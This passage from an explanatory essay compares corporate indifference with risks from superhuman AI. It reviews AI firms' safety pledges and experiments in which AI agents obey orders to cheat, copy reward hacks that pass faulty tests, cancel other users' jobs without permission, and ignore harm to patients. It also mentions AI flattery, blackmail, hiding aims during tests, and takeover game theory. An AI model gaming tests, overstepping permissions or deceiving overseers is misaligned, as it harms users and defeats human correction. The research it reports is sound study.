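The most likely explanation is that scientists and managers who cared about the patients worked at a company that could afford to let them help. Ivermectin was already earning Merck a lot of money as an animal drug. Shleifer's model predicts this kind of generosity from firms with money to spare, but wealth was clearly not enough on its own, since DuPont was also rich when it decided to keep polluting.

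The heads of DuPont's business units made that decision, whereas Merck's chief executive was a doctor who had run the company's research laboratories. Two cases can't prove that this explains the different outcomes, but they suggest that it matters who inside a company has the power to decide.

### What AI developers have promised

AI developers have said in advance how they will protect the public, so their promises can be compared with their conduct. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, which promised to make sure their products were safe before release, keep their systems secure and earn the public's trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest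 for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, where most companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, so a company that kept its promises but didn't publish the details would lose points. Companies are especially likely to withhold details about security, because describing a defence can help a thief. They also have a selfish reason to protect their model weights, which are among their most valuable property. The low scores are therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check the promises than that the companies broke them. No law penalised a company for breaking its promises.

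OpenAI made a more ambitious promise through its legal structure. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their profits, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. It said it needed far more capital than donors would give, and that investors wanted ordinary shares.

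Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, examined the plan. In May 2025, after talking to both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The restructuring, completed that October, preserved the non-profit's right to appoint the company's directors, gave it about a quarter of the shares, and removed the caps on investors' profits.

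Investors pushed OpenAI to loosen its original rules, and public officials pushed it to keep some of them. The outcome fits Hart and Zingales's view that a social mission lasts longer when its supporters control the votes than when it is only written in a charter. This is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders care about the public. They may have believed that OpenAI would do less good with less money, but they also stood to run a much larger company.

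### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with a stated focus on safety. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set stricter safeguards for more capable AI systems and included a promise that could have seriously hurt its business. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

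In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally. The main reason it gives is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

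Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an announcement. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that no one could currently protect model weights against the most capable states.

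Critics thought Anthropic had given in to commercial pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some concluded that such promises from AI companies are worthless. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which Anthropic mentioned "heightened competition". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive asked what sense it made to pause alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

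An example shows why the decision is hard to interpret. Suppose a pause would cost a company $50 and would prevent $100 of expected harm to other people if its rivals also paused. The company would pause if it gave other people's welfare more than half the weight of its own profit. But if its rivals carried on, a pause might prevent only $10 of harm. The company would then pause only if it gave other people's welfare more than five times the weight of its own profit, so even a company that cared about strangers as much as itself would not pause.

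The participants who let the mice die because others would do so anyway were in a similar position, as was Enron's finance chief, who thought the company would simply have replaced him. The argument that others would do it anyway is sometimes correct, but also convenient. Anthropic itself estimates how much good a pause would do, and it earns more money if that estimate is low. It also withdrew the promise early. According to the policy itself, the situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen".

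The new policy would reveal more about Anthropic's concern when a pause would clearly help. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to delay if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Keeping the first promise could mean giving up a valuable lead when no rival was forcing it to.

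However, Anthropic decides whether it has a lead, and the delay ends when it no longer believes it does. Its board can also change the policy after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee its mission. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026. A safety rule that directors can rewrite so easily is weak evidence that the company's concern will last.

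The original policy had some effect. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop the stronger safeguards it introduced in May 2025 against people using its models to make biological or chemical weapons. No law specifically required these safeguards, but a company that cared only about profit might have introduced them too. Anthropic says it could introduce them at a reasonable cost, and the company's reputation would have suffered enormously if one of its models had helped someone make such a weapon.

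### Internal problems and unreleased models

Outside pressure on AI developers also depends on what they tell the public. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company must promptly tell its board about any confirmed violation that involves a serious safety risk. The company may also tell the public, but the policy doesn't require it to. Anthropic does promise not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

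Keeping a model off the market seems a clearer sacrifice when the company gives up sales. OpenAI gave up little when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, in February 2019, because it was not yet selling its models. It feared that people would misuse the program, and released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

A company that sells its models would give up much more by withholding one. But its restraint would still be hard to interpret, because releasing a model it can't control could lead to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. It could also profit from an unreleased model by using it for its own research. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report covering any internal model that does large-scale research without human direction, but outsiders would still depend largely on the company to tell them such a model exists.

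## Experiments with AI agents working in teams and markets

Employees can resist the organisation they work for. DuPont's medical department argued against using C8, and a clerk who receives an illegal order can refuse it or call a newspaper. Companies are now giving some of their employees' work to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as email and programming software. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) predicts that some institutions will mix people and agents and others will consist only of agents, because agents are faster or cheaper. If agents obey orders that people would refuse, replacing employees with agents removes an internal restraint on the organisation.

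### Orders to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave the same dishonest instructions to people and to machines. They asked 390 Americans to write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Each roll paid one cent per point reported, so the most profitable instruction was to report a six every time. Another 975 people acted as human agents and earned more if they followed their instructions.

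About a quarter of the instruction writers asked for some cheating, and they asked it no more often of machines than of people. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, while about half of the human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. In a second task, agents declared income that was subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross. The machines obeyed about 60% of the orders to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people obeyed only about 25–40% of the orders to cheat fully.

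The difference matters more when a fraud needs several people to go along with it. Suppose it needs five clerks who decide independently. If each obeys 40% of the time, all five will obey about 1% of the time. If each obeys 95% of the time, that rises to about 77%. But five copies of one AI model would not decide independently. If one copy refuses an order, the other four probably will too, so they may all obey or all refuse.

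People also cheated more when they could avoid spelling out what they wanted. In separate experiments with simple algorithms, about 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls, compared with about 75% of those who wrote a rule for each possible roll and only about 15% of those who set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A manager who tells an AI agent to raise profits without saying how is in much the same position as the people who set the dial.

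The most effective remedy was a sentence added to the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting the rolls. A general reminder about fairness changed GPT-4's behaviour, but the other three models still mostly obeyed the user. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one could earn more than 60 cents from the die rolls, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models would do in a real company.

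### Colleagues who stopped emailing the objectors

AI agents do sometimes object. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set up teams that worked like a consulting firm, with managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. The ten client requests were based on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One, based on a lender accused of discrimination, came from a regional bank that wanted to grow. For comparison, a single agent running on the same model received the same request and a list of the team's roles, and simulated the discussion by itself.

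Another AI model scored the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused the job more often, which earned a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

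In some teams, agents who raised ethical concerns got no reply, and their colleagues then dropped them from later emails, so the agent writing the proposal heard mainly from those willing to help. Agents with a narrow job, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, tended not to raise concerns. The agents could write only to their contacts within the team, so the experiment can't show whether they would have reported the firm to a regulator, as a human consultant in their position could. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent involved in one real attack by a swarm of AI agents tried to report or stop it.

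### Why teams missed more patients

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why teams behave worse. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for at most 14.

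In the first task, either one agent wrote the whole program or a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model. The second task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers but contain little misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points the safety score changed when a team replaced a single agent. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second.

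| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

A drop of 59 points means the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that did well on one task will do well on another.

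Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, so they had an AI model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to do each of these things. Coders who noticed a problem outside their own part of the program sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

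Across all models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. This is a correlation, and the AI that read the records knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its notes. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

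These agents had less excuse than the people in the mouse experiment, where one member's refusal usually saved no mice. A single coder who fixed the program could have saved patients whatever the others did. But the coders also stuck to their assigned task and left other people's files alone, as developers usually want.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap with single agents either. The best approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This brought teams up to the level of single agents on the sepsis task and close to it on the news task for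 every model except Opus 4.6. Like a safety officer who can halt a factory's production, this coder had both the duty and the authority to act.

### How cheating spreads

Agents in a team can also learn bad habits from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task that was impossible. Most of the 17 experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

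In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a file showing their teammates' submissions. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to the wording of the team's instructions rather than to being in a team. The instructions included a sentence saying the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

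After that, the cheating spread quickly. Among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the file instead presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated. Agents seem to have found both permission to cheat and a working method in the file, and an agent working alone could find both in its own notes.

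Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Early warnings from honest colleagues worked better. When the file included one cheater and the cheat was not labelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An AI that objects can therefore be effective, but it may have little influence after management has approved the wrong thing.

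Vaid also placed a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first agents copied the cheat, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. But on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the habit did not always last. The experiment shows how agents come to break a rule, but because the cheating had no victims, it does not show how they would weigh a rule against somebody's life.

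### One agent each, or one for everybody

The agents in these teams shared a goal. In many real situations, each person will have their own agent, and the agents will compete for the same money, appointments or equipment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent serving everyone, using 77 scenarios and five recent models.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had to share a night's computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Larger groups also had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16.

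Agents running on the OpenAI and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work overall, so a company that measured only total output might prefer the agents that interfered.

In another setting, the agents placed a group order for food or booked a trip, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team did. In at least 94% of team runs, somebody had sent the agent that placed the order a message about the request. But the message often hadn't reached that agent before it paid, much as other captains hadn't heard about ferries sailing with open doors. Someone whose request went unmet might still conclude that the agents didn't care. Paliskara and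 colleagues reran failed orders with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these orders then met the request, compared with 46% of those they reran unchanged.

Agents at a fully booked clinic had to find urgent patients an appointment in time, which meant moving a routine patient to another day. When information about a patient arrived in several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time and a single agent 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, at least one agent had learned all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving anyone. Clear instructions to insist on a same-day appointment and to act on what other callers said raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%. So the agents could do the job, but without those instructions they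 were too ready to leave the calendar as it was.

### Training a model to win customers

A market can change the agents themselves, because developers may train them on whatever sells. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which each wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. An AI playing 20 different customers, voters or readers chose between pairs of messages and explained its choices. The researchers then trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the explanations. The table shows how often a separate AI found problems in the messages before and after the training that included explanations.

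| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

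Nine of the ten rates went up, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Among 1,000 sales pitches, training added about four misleading ones for Qwen and three for Llama. Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

Dishonesty also does not fully explain why the trained models won. Llama's new sales pitches beat its old ones about 56% of the time, with both simulated customers and real people. Qwen's won only 50.5% of the time, even though they had become more misleading. The abstract makes the trade-off look neater by pairing a 6.3% sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deception from a different training run. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deception rose by 5.7%.

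The customers saw only the pitches, so they could not know that the "silicone" material in one pitch for a watch case was invented. Nobody returned a product, left a bad review or sued. The experiment therefore resembles a market in which buyers can't check quality and sellers face no liability. The evidence on companies also suggests that such markets would have the most deception.

### Group structure and training

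Researchers can isolate the effect of a group's structure by changing how the agents work together while keeping the model fixed, and the effect of its members by changing the model while keeping the structure fixed. Shen and colleagues did both. On a scale from 0 to 1, consulting teams of Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 lower on ethics than single agents. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap was less than 0.05. In a news recommendation task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in teams, but the gap between teams and single agents was 0.14 with both models.

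The team's structure mattered less, with only a modest effect on ethics across 90 versions of the consulting firm that differed in size, hierarchy and roles. However, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that models playing a simple coordination game could develop biases that none of them had individually, and that group size affected the result differently for different models.

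A small gap between teams and single agents doesn't always mean that the teams behave ethically. GPT-4.1 showed no gap in the consulting tasks because it scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. Training can also make members resist a bad group. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a cheat the system had accepted, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That result may not hold for other tasks or versions, since another study that Vaid cites found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Models differ in ability as well as training, so comparing them can't show which part of the training was responsible.

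Simulated tasks limit what these experiments can show about either cause. The sepsis task forced a choice between lives and money, and a program that treated everybody would have earned a perfect safety score. Real hospitals have doctors who would notice if a program sent dying patients home. The agents in the consulting firm knew their clients only from a written request, and no one carried out their proposals. An agent might be more careful with real people, or less careful after months of routine work.

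Most of these studies also compare a team of AI agents with a single AI agent, not with a team of people. Although they show that a group of agents can behave worse than its members would alone, as groups of people can, they don't show that an AI consulting firm would behave worse than a human one. Only Köbis and colleagues gave people and machines the same job, and they used older models.

These teams may soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many existing teams consist of ordinary models with elaborate instructions, and predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork instead. A team rewarded for finishing projects on budget could learn to exclude objectors more efficiently, but it would have a reason to listen to them if it also lost reward when its program missed a sick patient.

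## How well the comparison with a superhuman AI holds

People could switch off or retrain the AI agents in these experiments. The argument about superhuman AI concerns a system that people couldn't control in these ways, and nobody has observed one. Supporters of the argument therefore use companies and governments as a precedent, which is helpful only if a superhuman AI would share whatever makes these institutions indifferent to people.

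### What the resemblance can prove

Ted Chiang took the resemblance as a reason to dismiss fears of AI, which he thought reflected billionaires' own business habits. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he wrote that the billionaires had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog, replied that the resemblance is real but can't show that AI is harmless. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't prove that people will never build one. He also thought Chiang had the history wrong, because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the alarm before technology executives did. The character of the people who warn of a danger is also poor evidence about the danger. Film stars campaign against global warming, but Hollywood's record of sexual harassment has no bearing on how much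 carbon dioxide warms the planet.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread Chiang. In their view, Chiang was writing about capitalism, and argued only that capitalism is dangerous in the ways billionaires fear AI will be. If so, Chiang and Alexander hardly disagree. But another reader quoted a passage about AI itself, in which Chiang called superintelligence such a vague idea that it could just as easily be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on obscure theorems. Not knowing what form an AI will take is no reason to expect a safe one. Even the mathematician could be dangerous if it wanted to use the Earth's matter to build itself a bigger brain.

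Alexander explains the resemblance more usefully by describing markets, politics and evolution as optimisation processes, which keep selecting whatever does best by one measure, such as money, votes or offspring. Facebook's staff know that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. A superhuman AI could likewise understand what people value and not care, if its training left it with a narrow aim. Other causes of corporate indifference apply less easily to AI. Bakan blames directors' legal duty to shareholders, and Hart and Zingales's amoral drift requires a stock market with many small owners. An AI system has no such duty or owners, although the company that builds it may have both.

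In the Arbital essay *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky rejects two arguments about companies and superintelligence. He says people who claim that superintelligences will be no more dangerous than companies are assuming that anything with a precedent must be harmless. Those who say that companies are the real danger are changing the subject, unless they have already shown that superintelligent AI is harmless or too unlikely to matter. He proposes comparing what companies and AI systems can do, one ability at a time.

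### Aims from a charter or from training

Anyone can read the law and the charter that set a company's purpose, but nobody can look up an AI's aims in the same way. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes how those aims form. A developer first trains a model to predict text, which gives it no other particular aim. The developer then rewards answers that follow instructions and ethical guidelines, and the model generalises from the examples. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and decides that the bedroom is fine. The developer also rewards correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, which seems to make models more inclined to pursue goals and better at pursuing them. Users then add their own instructions, and the resulting aims may not match anybody's.

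Training could make an AI safer than a company, because a developer can reward concern for people for its own sake, whereas the directors Bakan describes must justify every kindness by the profit it brings. But the developer can't easily tell whether the training worked, which makes an AI more dangerous. As in the machine guard example for companies, the difficulty is that good behavior can have different motives. A model that cares about people and a model whose only goal is to pass its tests will give the same answers as long as the developer rewards good ones.

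AI developers have often produced models with aims they didn't intend. In 2025, a version of ChatGPT that had learned to win users' approval flattered them, encouraged dangerous ideas and reinforced paranoid and suicidal thoughts, according to Arbel and colleagues. In simulations that gave leading models conflicting goals, some attempted blackmail. In an extreme version, models took actions that would foreseeably have killed someone had the situation been real. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that models may hide unwanted aims during safety tests.

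Researchers designed many of these situations to provoke bad behaviour, and the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have done better in some tests, including some of the experiments with AI teams, so training can improve models' behaviour, though not yet reliably. No test of this kind can show whether the improvement would last in a model that people could no longer correct.

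In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also points out that most people can't easily discard their compassion, whereas researchers routinely change what an AI system pursues. A careful developer can therefore correct a system's bad aims, but a reckless developer can also remove its good ones.

### Members who can refuse

List describes companies as a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. But he notes that people make up a company, whereas they only create an AI system, much as parents create a child without being part of the adult she becomes. A company can act only when some of its members do, while an AI may need little or no human help once it is running.

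An indifferent AI is more dangerous than an indifferent company because a company depends on people with their own values and interests. Arbital observes that even tobacco companies consist of people who might balk if their employer tried to turn them into paperclips. An executive who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison, while the company would get much of the benefit. A company that tried to kill everyone would need help from people who would also die. The worst corporate crimes may therefore be a poor guide to the worst that an AI could do.

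However, human members protect some people better than others, which is why the Congo's rubber companies recruited their sentries from distant areas. Members also have motives that an AI need not have, such as the wish for higher pay that drove those companies' European agents. DuPont's doctors couldn't turn their concern into company policy. If a developer made a single AI system care about people, it would have no sales department to overrule that concern. But the AI teams show that this advantage can disappear when several agents share the work.

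### Speed, copying and quality of thought

Companies are superhuman mainly at work they can divide among many people, according to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers. They can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity, because their numbers could not make up for Einstein's better thinking. Arbital makes a similar point about the board game Go. In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its best player for a match, but it couldn't have played much better than that person.

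Outsiders can keep up with a company because its critics think as fast as its managers do and can often see a better strategy than the one it is following. They might not keep up with an AI that thinks faster, improves its own software and runs as many copies of itself as its computers allow. Bengio adds that computers can share what they learn by exchanging trillions of numbers, while people exchange only a few bits of information per second by talking.

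Courts would have particular trouble keeping up. Suppose a lawsuit takes three years, and an AI gets as much done in a day as a company does in a year. By the time the court ruled, the AI would have done more than a thousand years of a company's work. Even at human speed, 21 years passed between DuPont's decision to keep polluting and its first large settlement.

Greater intelligence could also prevent harm that would damage an AI's own aims. The ferry disaster and China's famine both hurt the organisations responsible, so a more competent agent would have avoided them even if it cared only about itself. But greater intelligence makes an AI more dangerous when harming people would advance its aims.

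### Rivals of equal power

Every company has to deal with other companies, governments, trading partners and an opinionated public. Arbital points out that these are all made up of people who think at the same speed as the company's own staff, whereas an AI might have no equal. A two-month lead over the next AI project is small by human standards, but a system that could improve itself quickly might make that lead unbeatable. It would then have no need to cooperate for the sake of future dealings, because it could take what it wanted.

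Several AI systems of about equal strength would be in a position more like that of companies. Bengio accepts that a large and varied set of safe systems could help stop a dangerous one. He most fears a sudden improvement that puts one system far ahead of people and all other AI. How much an indifferent AI could get away with therefore depends partly on how quickly and evenly AI improves, which we can't predict from the history of companies.

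### Dependence on people

Alison Gopnik replied to Hillis that people had on average become healthier and safer as companies and states spread. She saw no principle that forces a company's goals to conflict with people's. Following the historian David Runciman, she traced such organisations to industrialisation. People at the time might have expected them to frustrate individuals' goals, and some did lose out, such as those who had grazed sheep on common land.

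Hillis answered that the outcome depends on the balance of power. People can still influence companies, but he thinks technology has done more to help large companies coordinate and gather resources than to help individuals influence them.

Gopnik's evidence counts against the idea that powerful organisations must make people worse off. It is weaker evidence that these organisations cared about people, because they needed people throughout the period she describes. Employers wanted fit workers, governments wanted taxpayers and soldiers, and shops wanted customers. Even a ruler interested only in his own tax income, like Olson's settled bandit, would have paid for clean water.

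A superhuman AI might not need anyone, and it could also let human rulers stop needing anyone. Suppose a citizen earns 30, and her ruler takes a third of it in tax and spends 6 on her health and schooling. He gains 4. If machines take over her work and she earns nothing, he loses 6. A ruler who cared only about revenue would then stop spending on her health and schooling.

This problem arises even if AI systems do exactly what their owners ask. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies and states serve people partly because they rely on human participation, and that people could gradually lose their influence as machines replace them. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compared this to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on oil money to neglect their citizens. The coalition model predicts similar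 neglect if AI allows a ruler to stay in power with fewer supporters. But oil wealth doesn't always lead to neglect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its governments still had to win elections.

People may also remain useful for longer than these writers fear. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research. Weyl said that AI systems cut off from people are dangerous because they lack corrective feedback, and less useful because they are not part of how people produce things. His example was Japanese factories after the Second World War, where workers who learned about the wider production process found ways to improve their own step. Such knowledge gives companies a reason to keep people involved today, but an AI that surpassed people at almost everything might find the improvements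 by itself.

### Whether trade would keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein think people and powerful AI systems could have good reasons to leave each other alone even if neither cares about the other. They begin with current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A developer would prefer a system that shares 80% of its goals to one that shares 40%, so it will want to shut down or retrain the less aligned system. A capable AI would foresee this and try to prevent it. The table shows what each side gets in their model, where an attack means trying to disable the other side permanently.

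| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Penalties for bad behaviour wouldn't deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down if they can. A peace treaty wouldn't help either, since no court would be left to enforce it against the winner.

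Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time and keep what it earned. In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. As evidence about people, they cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict, and the finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today.

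The calculation depends on how long the trade is likely to last. If every exchange had a 0.1% chance of being the last, each side could expect about a thousand exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, and attacking would yield more than trading. Fear could also prevent trade from starting, because an AI that expects people to attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading.

Another problem is that the 5,000 is a one-time gain in the model, while the gains from trade keep growing. An AI that seized all the world's computers could go on using them. If the computers earned it 4 in the time trade would have earned it 3, the attack would be more attractive the longer the AI planned to be around.

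People have also destroyed or conquered valuable trading partners. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of rich merchants of Jewish descent even though this drove away much of the country's commerce. The East India Company had traded in Bengal for more than a century before it began to tax the population.

Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing it would lose her $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. An AI that was short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its machines, because controlling repair robots would use chips that were more valuable elsewhere. This could continue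 however capable the AI became. But they accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy.

Suppose a person needs energy worth 5 a day to the AI and can do work worth 2 a day. The AI won't pay her enough to live on, so she could starve without anyone breaking a contract. If she already owns the energy she needs, the AI would gain 5 by taking it and lose 2 in work, so it would rob her if it could do so for less than 3. Her work isn't valuable enough to protect her, so she survives only if something else makes the robbery unprofitable.

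### Law when people have nothing to sell

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks law could provide that protection. He compares living among vastly superior machines to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for a country with low prices where nobody will rob her, and she needn't worry much about the inhabitants' values. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on their property if the machines kept the peace with them under the same law the machines used among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently.

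*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are*, a reply to Hanson, points out that people would give up a lot by settling for an AI that merely traded with them, because one that wanted them to flourish would do far more for them. Hanson's proposal is therefore better as a safeguard in case training fails than as a substitute for trying to give AI good aims.

Real retirees also benefit from their neighbours' consciences, so their safety is weak evidence of what law can do alone. Another reply to Hanson, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, tries to separate the effects of law from those of conscience. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must recruit a majority, and each person he approaches might report him. Those who join must also worry that they will be in the next minority to be robbed. Neither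 deterrent requires compassion, so both could work on machines.

These deterrents would be much weaker if a few AI systems held most of the power, or if most AI systems were copies of one model. Copies might all reach the same decision without recruiting anyone. The fear of being next would also fade if people were clearly a separate group, because the AI systems could rob them and stop there. The reply therefore recommends developing many kinds of AI, encouraging trade and friendships between people and AI systems, and applying the same laws to both. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves without oversight.

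Advanced AI systems may not need human-style law. According to the abstract of a 2024 University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, rules help people because people have limited memories, favour their friends and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Advanced AI systems may not have these limitations, so they might keep the peace among themselves in some other way that leaves people out. Hanson's condition would then fail.

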